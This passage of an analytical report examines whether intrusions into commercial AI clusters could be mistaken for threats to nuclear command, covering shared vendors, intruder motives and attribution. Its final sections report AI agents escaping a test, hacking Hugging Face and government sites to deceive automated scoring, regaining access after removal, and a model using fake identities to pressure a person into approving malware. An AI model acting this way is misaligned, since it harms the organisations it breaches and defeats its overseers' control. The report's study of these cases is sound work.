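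These are nuclear tasks by the test above, or would be once the armed forces relied on them. Whether they create a link to an AI cluster depends on where the software runs. The United States has used computers to process radar data for air defence and missile warning since the early Cold War. A new program for this work would add a connection to a company's cluster if it ran in a commercial cloud, but not if it ran on the warning system's own computers. US officials also look for confirmation from independent sensors, so a fault in the analysis of one data stream should not by itself convince them that missiles are coming.

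Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, has said openly that it wants to use AI. In March 2025 its then commander, General Anthony Cotton, told the Senate that AI would help people make decisions faster. In the statement, which Hays quotes, he asked for advanced platforms that work across several levels of classification and saw opportunities to bring AI "into the nuclear systems architecture". Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, described integrating AI and autonomous systems alongside the modernisation of nuclear command.

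Cotton's words are hard to reconcile with Shanahan's finding, in the same year, that no nuclear state appears to intend to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two may differ mainly over what counts as direct. Hays writes that the United States has made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, but AI could still enter many of the surrounding systems without one. If Strategic Command gets platforms that span several classification levels, it will need ways to move data between networks of different secrecy, and each of those connections will need protection against intruders.

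In War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp conclude that nuclear uses of AI are a lower priority than planning, intelligence and office work. The only nuclear progress they mention is in cybersecurity for nuclear command. If an AI model helps to look for intruders in nuclear networks, a spy who broke into the cluster that trained it might learn which intrusions it misses. Officials could then doubt that the nuclear networks were free of intruders, even if nobody had entered them.

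The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a faster change. Citing contracts and commanders' statements, it argues that the AI used against Iran is "now coming to the nuclear arsenal". Its main concern is what the Pentagon calls "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off. AI would help predict a launch and identify what to disable. This contradicts Scharre and Depp less than it seems to, because a system that watches another country's missiles need not have any role in commanding one's own. If a company's cluster ran such a system, an intrusion there might cause the fear that Acton calls the damage-limitation window.

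As far as is publicly known, the US nuclear weapons laboratories have brought commercial AI closer to nuclear weapons than any of the agreements on classified networks, but they use it for research. In January 2025 OpenAI announced it would install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists from the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. The laboratories use supercomputers to study how warheads age and whether they would work, because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. This work does not help detect an attack or transmit an order.

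Some AI data centres may be near nuclear weapons facilities without sharing their networks or tasks. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centres, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina. Oak Ridge has a plant that makes uranium parts for warheads, and Savannah River processes tritium, a gas that warheads need. The Air Force also invited companies to build AI data centres on unused land at five of its bases. Renting such land does not connect a company to a military network, although the company might share a power line, a gate or a security force with the site. Someone who knows only a data centre's address could easily assume that it has closer ties to the military.

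### China and Russia

The evidence on China concerns state supercomputing centres more than commercial AI clusters. In 2015 the US Department of Commerce restricted exports to China's National University of Defense Technology and to supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin, saying it believed their Tianhe machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities". In 2021 it added centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou and three companies, citing their role in building supercomputers for China's military. Such national centres also serve universities and industry, so if the American claims are right, civilian and military users may share some of the machines. However, the nuclear work the department described in 2015 was weapons research rather than nuclear command.

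Commercial links are harder to judge. In 2025 a senior US official accused the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of helping China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military unit can download a model and run it on its own computers without connecting to DeepSeek's cluster. A foreign official who read that the Chinese army used DeepSeek might still conclude that the company's data centre was a military target.

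In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. The agreement covers who decides whether to use the weapons, but not whose computers prepare the information for that decision. Either government could therefore use a commercial cluster to sort its warning data without breaking the agreement.

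Russia has at least one centre that resembles an entangled hub. The National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which opened in 2014, combines a command centre for strategic nuclear forces with one for conventional operations, and Russian officials have advertised its supercomputing power. By Schneider's reasoning, an enemy might want to attack such a place in a conventional war, which would also endanger nuclear command. But the centre is a military headquarters, and its existence is not evidence that Russia's commercial AI clusters have any role in nuclear command.

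Russia is also the usual example of automation in nuclear command. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, mentions the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, now better known as Perimeter, to show that the issue is old. The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the 1980s, long before large AI clusters existed, so that it could retaliate even after an attack had killed its leadership. The fact that Perimeter is automated does not mean that it depends on an AI cluster.

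The table below shows what each main case belongs to and what kind of link it could create with a commercial AI cluster.

| Case | What the work belongs to | Possible link to a commercial AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' models on Pentagon classified networks | Conventional command, as far as the stated purposes show | Models trained in commercial clusters and copied to government machines |
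| AI for targeting in the Iran war | Conventional command | A conventional task, if the models ran in a company's cluster |
| Software for missile tracks and threat data | Nuclear command (warning), planned or in development | A nuclear task, if it ran in a company's cluster |
| AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command | Nuclear command | Through the cluster that trained the model |
| OpenAI's model at Los Alamos | Weapons research | A model trained elsewhere and copied to the laboratory |
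| Private data centres on Energy Department or Air Force land | Mere location | None from location alone |
| Chinese national supercomputing centres | Weapons research, according to the United States | Shared machines, if civilian and military users take turns |
| Russia's National Defence Management Centre | Nuclear and conventional command | None known |

Public evidence therefore shows that AI clusters already share networks or tasks with conventional military command, while links to nuclear command are mainly plans or possibilities. Secrecy probably skews this evidence, since governments have more reason to publicise a chatbot for office staff than a change to missile warning. Leaders with access to classified information might know of stronger nuclear links, or that a cluster that worries outsiders has none.

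### Two hard cases

If a company trains models only for businesses, has no military customers and shares no network with anyone who does, an intruder could not cross from its cluster into military systems, and nuclear command would not depend on the cluster. The owner state's leaders could link an intrusion there to nuclear command only by mistake, and checking the company's contracts and network plans should correct that mistake.

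An intrusion is harder to assess if another firm has sold the company's model to the armed forces, and the armed forces copied the weights after the intrusion began. Engineers can compare a digital fingerprint of the military copy with one from the company's own file. A match would show only that nobody changed the file on the way, not that the company's file was sound to begin with. Testing the model for hidden flaws could take far longer, but the armed forces could go back to an older copy in the meantime. How worried they should be depends on the model's task. If it drafts supply orders, the suspected tampering has nothing to do with nuclear command, however large or famous the cluster is.

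A weapons laboratory's supercomputer that simulates how warheads age belongs to weapons research and lies outside nuclear command as defined here, though most people would call it a nuclear computer. If it stopped for a month, the outage would not delay any warning or keep a launch order from reaching a submarine.

An intruder in the laboratory's computer could still do serious harm. Stolen designs might help a rival improve its own warheads, and evidence of a defect might lead the rival to doubt that the owner's weapons would work. These dangers would develop over years, and the stolen files need not reveal where any missile or submarine is. The intrusion would become an urgent concern for nuclear command only if the intruder could also reach warning or launch systems through the laboratory's network.

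Nuclear weapons laboratories try to keep sensitive computers off the internet, but their own staff can get around the precautions. In 2018 Russian authorities detained several engineers at Sarov, a secret city where Russia designs nuclear warheads, for trying to mine cryptocurrency on a laboratory supercomputer. News reports at the time said the machine was supposed to stay offline, and that the security department found out when the engineers tried to connect it to the internet.

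By these definitions, an intrusion into a commercial cluster that filters missile-warning data is a more immediate danger to nuclear command than one into the laboratory's computer. Leaders who heard of both might well worry more about the laboratory, because the words "nuclear weapons laboratory" would alarm them at once, while someone would have to explain why a company's data centre mattered.

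## Vendors and staff who serve both AI clusters and the military

Two computer systems that share no network can still be open to the same intruder if one company supplies both. A technology company might keep its military image analysis on separate machines, far from the cluster that trains its commercial models. But if the same engineers maintain both systems, or both install updates from the same software maker, a break-in at one raises doubts about the security of the other.

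An intruder who breaks into a supplier may reach many of its customers at once. Access to one customer's AI cluster is usually not enough to reach the supplier's other customers, unless the cluster holds something that also works elsewhere, such as a password or secret key.

### Five routes through a common supplier

Software updates are the best-known route from a vendor into its customers' systems. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, explains in *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) that an intruder can enter a software maker's network and tamper with a product before customers receive it. Customers then install the malicious code themselves, giving the intruder a hidden way into their systems. An air gap would stop the intruder from sending commands or collecting files, but staff may carry the same update across the gap on a disk,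 and some malware needs no further instructions. Software makers use secret signing keys to mark their products as genuine. A separate key for military software helps only if the maker builds that software separately, because otherwise the maker may sign code that someone has already altered.

Identity services check who is logging in and what they may open. In 2023 Chinese hackers entered the cloud mailboxes of senior US officials and downloaded about 60,000 State Department emails, according to the news organisation ProPublica. They used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof of a valid log-in. Anyone who controls a shared identity service can pose as a legitimate user on every system that relies on it. Separate keys and user lists would block this, and so would an air gap, because a forged log-in is useless without a connection. Separate staff would not be enough if their accounts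 depended on the same service.

Suppliers also use remote administration tools to install fixes, change settings and restart machines. An intruder who takes over these tools may be able to do the same, or shut a system down. Engineers have to come to the site to work on an air-gapped system. Where military systhave no air gap, separate administrator accounts, keys and computers for military work would keep an intruder who had taken over the commercial tools from using them on military systems.

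GAO notes that threats can enter hardware during manufacture, assembly or distribution, so it can arrive already compromised. If a device's firmware, the basic software built into it, has been altered, an intruder can have access that survives even if engineers wipe the machine and reinstall everything else. An air gap does not keep altered firmware out, although it makes the device harder to control from outside. Buying from different makers helps more than using separate staff and keys at the data centre, which does little. However, breaking into a finished AI cluster does not give an intruder any control over processors that the armed forces have already installed elsewhere.

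An intelligence service could recruit an engineer who works on both AI clusters and military systems, or steal that engineer's passwords. It would also learn how the systems are laid out and where they are weak. An air gap offers limited protection because the engineer can walk into the isolated room. Separate keys do not help much when one person holds both. The main safeguard is to use separate staff, which costs more.

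In the hypothetical standoff, investigators could check two of these routes, the shared staff and the shared log-in system, even if the cluster and the image-analysis machines were in different cities.

### Companies with both AI clusters and defence contracts

Most companies that run or use the largest American AI clusters also work for the US armed forces. *Data Centers on the 21st Century Battlefield* (Rough, 2025) names Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google as hosts of national security work, including the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). The Pentagon set up the JWCC contract in December 2022, with a $9 billion ceiling, so that military organisations could buy cloud services at every classification level. In mid-2025 it announced AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The 2026 agreements on AI for classified networks involved many of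 the same companies.

| Company | Part in large AI clusters | US defence work |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Runs clusters for Anthropic and other customers | JWCC, 2026 agreement |
| Google | Runs clusters for its own models and for customers | JWCC, 2025 contract, 2026 agreement |
| Microsoft | Runs clusters for its own models and for OpenAI | JWCC, 2026 agreement |
| Oracle | Runs clusters for OpenAI and other customers | JWCC, 2026 agreement |
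| OpenAI | Trains models largely in other companies' data centres | 2025 contract, 2026 agreement |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Runs its own clusters | 2025 contract, 2026 agreement through SpaceX |
| Anthropic | Trains models largely in other companies' data centres | 2025 contract, then declared a supply-chain risk in March 2026 |
| Nvidia | Makes processors for most large American clusters | 2026 agreement |

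A company can serve both AI clusters and the military without having any employee with access to both kinds of system. The most secret government cloud regions, for example, have their own cleared staff. An investigator would need to know whether the two kinds of system share a log-in service, an update system or a repair team, but could not learn this from contract announcements.

Rough also points out that US military doctrine has no fully worked-out model for relying on infrastructure that private companies own. As a result, the company may hold the records officials need to assess an intrusion.

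Much less is public about comparable Chinese firms. In January 2025 the Pentagon added Tencent, which trains AI models and runs a large cloud business, to its list of Chinese military companies, which already included Huawei. Tencent called its inclusion a mistake. The list reflects an American judgement about companies' military ties and does not identify any cluster or engineer that serves the Chinese army. Chinese leaders presumably know far more about those ties. If they found an American intruder in a Tencent data centre, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had good reason to worry about military systems.

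### SolarWinds, 2020

The Texas company SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring and managing networks. GAO traces the intrusion into the company to January 2019 and attributes it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. The intruders put a backdoor, or hidden entrance, into a genuine version of Orion, and from early 2020 they used it to enter the networks of government agencies and companies. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not alert federal agencies until December.

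By then the intruders had access to many more networks than they had explored. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued on 5 January with the FBI and two intelligence bodies, put the number of affected customers at about 18,000. Investigators had found fewer than ten federal agencies where the intruders had gone further.

The malware did reach the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads. A spokeswoman confirmed in The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack* that it had affected the agency's business networks. In the department's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020), she said that investigators had so far found it only on business networks and that it had not affected essential national security functions. The department disconnected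 the vulnerable software.

The NNSA designs, builds, maintains and dismantles warheads, but it does not transmit launch orders. Those orders travel through nuclear command systems, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The United States Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026) compares to a nervous system connecting the missiles, submarines and bombers. Strategic Command is responsible for those systems, as Admiral Correll told the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*.

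Nuclear command seems to have escaped compromise. In U.S. Strategic Command's *Interview with the Defense Writers Group* (2021), Admiral Charles Richard, then the commander, said on 8 January that his systems were working fully and that he had seen no sign of compromise. He said nuclear command runs "in relative isolation" and does not face the same threats as the wider government. When a reporter pressed him, he said his staff had taken "a handful of actions on a handful of systems" out of 204. He would not describe the actions, beyond saying that they followed orders from the military's cyber defenders. They may have been simple precautions, and they do not show that any nuclear system ran Orion. Even so, the staff of a fairly isolated command had to check its systems for a problem that began at an ordinary software company.

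The wider Pentagon was more exposed. In early 2021, Dave Frederick of US Cyber Command said the intruders had gained a "toehold" but there was no evidence of a compromise in defence networks, according to The Record's *Cyber Command*. Outsiders cannot fully check these assurances because the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Department of Defense Components' Response to the SolarWinds Orion Compromise* (2022) is classified, although a redacted copy exists.

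The government's January statement called the campaign an intelligence-gathering effort of probable Russian origin. In April the White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) formally attributed it to the SVR with high confidence. The document still called the campaign espionage, but added that the SVR could "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems. Washington sanctioned six Russian technology companies and expelled ten Russian diplomatic staff in response to the campaign, election interference and other acts. It also warned against relying on suppliers whose software developers or remote support staff are in Russia.

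Nothing in this public record suggests that officials feared a disabling strike. But they had advantages that the leaders in the invented standoff lack. There was no military crisis with Russia, and they could take more than three months to move from "likely" to "high confidence".

The isolation that Richard relied on may also change. Some of it may simply result from the equipment's age. Breaking Defense's *NC3 Next Will Improve Nuke Cyber Defenses, Says STRATCOM* (2021) reports that nuclear command radios and terminals sit in some 62 systems and platforms, many of them from the 1980s. In April 2021, Breaking Defense reported that Richard wanted to move the whole system out of "legacy modes of operation" to keep up with new threats. Modern equipment should be easier to defend, but it could also bring in more software from companies that also serve other customers.

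### SharePoint, 2025

In July 2025 intruders exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. Many organisations were already running the faulty program, so the intruders did not need to break into Microsoft or tamper with an update. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had been using such flaws since at least 7 July, according to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025). The company released a patch on 8 July, according to ProPublica, but the intrusions continued.

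Hackers exploiting a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint reached the Department of Energy on 18 July. The department's press secretary confirmed that they had entered the network of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), according to Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025). A person familiar with the matter said in Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been taken. Responsibility for this breach is less clear, because Microsoft was still investigating whether other groups had used the same flaw.

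Officials presented the incident as a limited technical problem. A spokesperson quoted by CPO Magazine said the department had suffered minimal impact, partly because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud, and was fixing or replacing the affected systems. Quartz noted that the flaw affected only customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers, so in this case greater reliance on the shared supplier's cloud reduced the damage.

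The department also described the damage within days, which suggests that not every vendor-related intrusion takes months to understand. However, a statement that no secrets are known to have been stolen does not prove that none were.

### China-based engineers and the Pentagon's cloud, 2025

The third case involved engineers working for the vendor rather than an intruder. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain Pentagon cloud systems for nearly a decade. Pentagon rules required people handling sensitive data to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. A former Microsoft manager told ProPublica that hiring enough Americans to do the work directly would have cost too much. The company instead hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the foreign engineers' commands for them.

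An engineer in China opened a support request, and an escort in the United States took it. They met in an online call, where the escort copied the engineer's commands into the government system. One contractor's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of these exchanges a month, with advertised pay starting at $18 an hour. Many escorts could not tell what the commands did. A former Microsoft engineer who worked on the arrangement said escorts would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

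The arrangement covered data at the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which are below classified but include material that directly supports military operations. The Pentagon's computing agency told ProPublica that escorts worked in selected unclassified environments, according to Fox News. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon terminates use of China-based engineers to support cloud systems* referred to classified networks, but the other accounts make it unlikely that the arrangement included them. ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had harmed a government system, but noted that this would be difficult to know. Microsoft said that its foreign staff had no direct access to customers' data or systems, and a former executive said that activity logs and other safeguards left little risk.

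Microsoft stopped using China-based engineers for Pentagon systems that month. In August, ProPublica reported, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to the company about a "breach of trust" and ordered an outside audit. A separate investigation would check whether the engineers had put anything unknown into the code. In September, according to ProPublica, the Pentagon banned support staff based in China and required technically qualified escorts. It also required companies to log each command and each engineer's country of origin. President Trump later signed a ban into law, ProPublica reported.

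The Pentagon's top officials said they had not known about the arrangement, and ProPublica found that a security plan Microsoft gave the department in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers. The department had awarded the contract and set the security rules, but its leaders did not know who was doing the maintenance, which weakens the assumption that a state knows its own systems well. In a crisis, officials who had just learned of such an arrangement might doubt the next assurance that a system was isolated.

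### Whether a shared vendor means anything

Many civilian organisations share vendors with the military. In 2020 SolarWinds claimed more than 300,000 customers, including all five military branches, the White House and over 425 of the 500 largest US companies. Krebs on Security (2020) noted that it was unclear how many of them used its Orion software. ProPublica found that Microsoft had used a similar escort arrangement in a cloud for civilian agencies. If sharing a supplier counted as a link to nuclear command, a bank or a supermarket chain could have one too.

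Officials can infer little about an intruder's aim from such a common link. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they initially think 1 in 100 intruders in AI clusters is after nuclear command and the rest are ordinary thieves, and that 90 per cent of those after nuclear command choose a cluster with a military supplier. If 90 per cent of thieves do so too, because nearly all clusters have such a supplier, learning of the shared supplier leaves the chance that an intruder is after nuclear command at 1 per cent. If only 10 per cent of thieves did so, the chance would rise to about 8 per cent. Real AI clusters are probably much closer to the first case.

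This is a good objection to using a shared vendor to support premise 4, that nuclear command is the real target. It is weaker against premises 2 and 3, because investigators also have to establish what the intruder could have reached. A thief who came for a model's weights may also have copied an administrator's password. Until engineers know whether that password opens a military system, they cannot tell the head of government that the problem is confined to the cluster.

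Ruling this out can be slow. GAO found that agencies responding to SolarWinds and to another intrusion, through Microsoft's email software, often struggled to share information, and that some had not kept the data investigators needed. In the email case, the intruders could keep their access even after customers installed the patch. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* warned that removing the SolarWinds intruders would be "highly complex and challenging". Investigators also had evidence that those intruders had used ways in other than SolarWinds' Orion software.

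The delay depends heavily on how the AI cluster and the warning centre are linked. If they use the same brand of network software, engineers may only need to check which version each has installed. If they share a log-in service, or one person has access to both, the check would take longer because engineers would have to examine what each account had done since the intruder got in. In the invented standoff, the intruder got in during the spring, and the head of government wants an answer by evening.

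## What an intruder in an AI cluster wants and what the defender sees

Engineers may need weeks to establish how far an intruder got, but officials will ask at once what the intruder wanted. A foreign intelligence service could have at least five reasons to break into an AI cluster: to copy model weights or unpublished research, follow a rival's progress, spoil a training run, keep hidden access to shut the cluster down later, or get into another network. Nuclear command is at stake only if that other network is part of it or the cluster itself does nuclear work.

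### Five reasons to break in

Theft is the most obvious motive, because whoever copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying to train it. Wildeford judges that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep China competitive even if its own AI industry fell behind.

A stolen model could also have military value. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, imagines a model trained on many classified documents. Governments normally keep such documents in separate compartments, but anyone who copied the model would get something close to all of their contents at once.

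Companies are trying to make model weights harder to steal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists tighter control over access to weights among the company's new safeguards. As defences improve, a thief will need deeper and longer access, so an intrusion meant only for theft may look more like preparation for sabotage.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so Chinese officials who found an American intruder in its cluster could not simply assume that the intruder had come to steal them. Unreleased models and research would still be worth stealing, but theft, the more innocent explanation, would be less convincing than it is for an American company that keeps its weights secret.

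A spy who only wants to follow a rival's progress may never need to enter the cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues write that at most AI companies, one unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone would be enough for this. An intruder who has reached the processors has gone further than such spying requires, so the motive is somewhat more likely to be theft or sabotage.

Corrupting a training run means altering the data or the weights so that the finished model performs badly. This may not require entering the cluster either. If the developer collects text from the public internet, the attacker could plant corrupted samples there. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that an attacker needs roughly the same number of corrupted samples however large the training set is.

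An intruder who wanted the ability to switch a cluster off would care more about its power and cooling controls than its models. Help Net Security notes that racks drawing more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, so anyone who could stop the cooling could stop the processors. Like the power stations Buchanan and Cunningham discuss, these controls contain little worth stealing, so an intruder there is more likely to be planning sabotage.

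Rival states' hackers are in constant contact with each other's networks, but Lohn writes that most of this contact has purposes other than pre-positioning, such as collecting intelligence. He adds that states might need less pre-positioning if advanced AI let them attack quickly whenever they wanted. Finding long-standing hidden access would then be weaker evidence of a planned attack, although finding none would also be less reassuring.

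Finally, the intruder may want login credentials for other systems. In May and June 2026, two waves of self-spreading malware went through widely used software packages. According to SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits*, the first wave infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of login credentials. A thief, a saboteur or someone trying to reach another network could have used them. The malware had spread through more than 170 packages, so its makers may not have been targeting OpenAI.

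### The ladder of sabotage in MAIM

MAIM gives a defender another reason to see spying as the first step towards something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a great power would see a rival's bid for AI dominance as a threat to its survival, whether the rival succeeded or lost control of its AI, and would therefore try to disable the project before it was finished. They think sabotage is easy enough that AI powers already deter each other in this way. They also give an example of how a state's actions against a rival's project could escalate.

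| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, staff devices and facilities |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly degrading training runs, making processors fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to assets unrelated to AI |

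Stealing weights is on the same rung as covert sabotage, even though it leaves the original model working and would normally count as espionage. A commenter under Wildeford's article, who appears to have worked on the MAIM proposal, argues that the gap between rival states' AI is what matters in MAIM, and that theft narrows this gap much as damage does. A defender who accepted this would see a stolen model as an attack on its AI programme.

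Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to expand their ability to carry out cyberattacks on AI projects, so that they would not have to bomb data centres. They suggest corrupting data or weights, interfering with the software that handles faulty processors, and undermining cooling or power. Training runs are unpredictable even when nothing is wrong, so the damage could pass for an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage because it would limit the diplomatic consequences. For the same reason, a defender who had just found an intruder might suspect sabotage behind every disappointing result or broken processor.

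Espionage comes first on the ladder because a saboteur has to know what to target. A defender who finds a spy can therefore reasonably ask whether sabotage will follow. But the first four rungs concern only AI projects and the buildings and power plants that serve them. An official who interpreted an intrusion as a step towards sabotage would therefore expect an attack on the AI project. That expectation competes with premise 4, the inference that nuclear command is the real target.

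Sabotage of AI development and an attack on nuclear command would also probably have different targets. MAIM concerns projects that might give one state dominance, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers. Saboteurs would therefore look mainly for large training clusters, whereas nuclear warning is more likely to depend on a cluster that runs finished models. If one cluster does both, shutting it down to stop training would also interrupt the military analysis.

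In the argument for MAIM, nuclear weapons are mostly something the attacker wants to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. A state that feared this could sabotage the AI project to preserve its own deterrent, without interfering with the other side's nuclear command.

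How much this should influence a defender depends on whether its rival thinks in these terms. Wildeford points out that governments do not yet operate under clear MAIM principles and that it is unclear which AI advances would provoke an attack. The article also notes that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. That possibility gives a cautious intruder a reason to go no further than spying.

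### What investigators can learn, and when

An investigation usually begins with an alert that reveals almost nothing about motive. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers, discovered an intrusion when its monitoring software connected several suspicious signals. Its staff then had to work out the scope of the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intruder that had collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend, leaving more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys.

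Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct these events in hours instead of the usual days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran a freely available model on its own computers. A company without such a model ready could lose much of the time it hoped to save.

By 16 July Hugging Face had closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It did not yet know whether the intruder had taken customers' or partners' data, or which AI model had carried out the intrusion. A defender can therefore sometimes remove an intruder before identifying it. Removing an intruder quickly, however, alerts it and may destroy evidence of its aim.

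The intruders' purpose was harder to establish than the scope of the intrusion. The intruders turned out to be AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out long series of actions without a person directing each step. These agents had escaped from a cybersecurity test at OpenAI. Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agents were looking for test materials and solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

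Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later read the agents' own records and concluded instead that the agents had already found a way to produce the answers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could deceive it. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions and correctly linked them to the test, but it still misjudged the motive. A state that finds a rival's software in a cluster is unlikely ever to see the rival's internal records.

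Without such records, investigators have to infer the aim from what the intruder touched.

| Aim | What would point to it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights or research | Copies of model files leaving the cluster | A search for flaws in a model that the armed forces also use |
| Watching progress | Interest in messages, plans and test results | Choosing a target for later sabotage |
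| Corrupting a training run | Unexplained changes to data or weights | Ordinary errors, or a disgruntled employee |
| Pre-positioning | Hidden access to power or cooling controls, with little copying | Malware that spread there by itself |
| Reaching another network | Attempts to use stolen passwords on connected systems | A thief trying every password |

Stolen passwords, a map of the network and long periods of inactivity are compatible with every row of the table. In the invented standoff, the software has been copying files since the spring. Theft is the best explanation if those files are model weights, but if they are lists of user accounts, the analysts have learned very little about the intruder's aim.

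An attempt to enter a military system would be more worrying, but it would not prove that the intruder was after nuclear command. Suppose again that 1 in 100 intruders in AI clusters is after nuclear command, and that 60 per cent of those would try a stolen password on a military system. If 5 per cent of the other intruders would also try one, an intruder who did so would have about an 11 per cent chance of being after nuclear command. If 30 per cent of the others would, the chance would be about 2 per cent. Intruders who try everything within reach may well be common. The agents at Hugging Face, for example, took credentials for databases, messaging, code and cloud services.

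Intruders have gone unnoticed for anywhere from days to most of a year. Hugging Face noticed its intruder within days. The SolarWinds intruders used their hidden access for most of 2020 before the US government raised the alarm. According to OpenAI's timeline, its agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May 2026, and the alert that led to a full investigation came almost eight weeks later, on 19 July.

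One OpenAI team had seen some of this activity in late May. After an outage in early July, the company removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, but the leaders in charge did not know how the agents had been communicating. The agents regained internet access by 8 July. A defender can therefore believe it has removed an intruder whose access it has only interrupted.

Attribution may take even longer. Lohn writes of waiting months or years, and the US government took about four months after the SolarWinds alert to formally blame Russia's intelligence service. All of these cases were eventually found and made public, so they do not show how long a typical intrusion lasts. But they suggest that it would not be extraordinary for software to have been in a cluster since the spring, and that an assessment by evening would be unusually fast.

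### When nobody ordered the intrusion

Attribution normally identifies a person or an organisation that chose the target. In the Hugging Face case nobody had chosen it, because OpenAI said the agents had taken dangerous actions "that no human directed". Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists other cases from the same year, including some that involved government websites.

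| Agents | Target | Date of intrusion or attempt | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | Hugging Face | July | 16 July, source on 21 July |
| OpenAI's | Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| Google's | Three companies | May | 18 September |
| Unconfirmed, possibly OpenAI's | Library and Archives Canada (failed attempts) | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |

Anthropic found three further intrusions only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, and disclosed them on 30 July. OpenAI's agents read public information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau in ways the company had not expected. The research group Transluce also found a failed attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack a US Education Department site.

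The full number of cases is disputed. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times and had publicly reported 27 of those cases. It also alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an escaping agent within minutes, but that the training run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. IBTimes UK notes that no court has tested these claims and that the figure of more than 80 does not mean 80 successful attacks.

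Forlini recounts that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion there had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. If anyone had accused OpenAI on 17 July, it would probably have denied responsibility and believed its denial. A government could be in the same position if the agents belonged to a company on its territory. During a crisis, the other side would struggle to tell the government's honest mistake from a lie.

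Acton worried that leaders might blame the wrong state for an intrusion. If the intruder is an AI agent, investigators could correctly trace it to a data centre in a rival state but wrongly conclude that the rival's government had sent it. This mistake might be harder to correct, because the technical evidence would point to the right country.

The trail might sometimes lead to a government office. In the summer of 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model created fake identities and used them to press a real person to approve its malware. An investigator who traced that attempt might have found a state agency running the test, although the agency had not asked for it.

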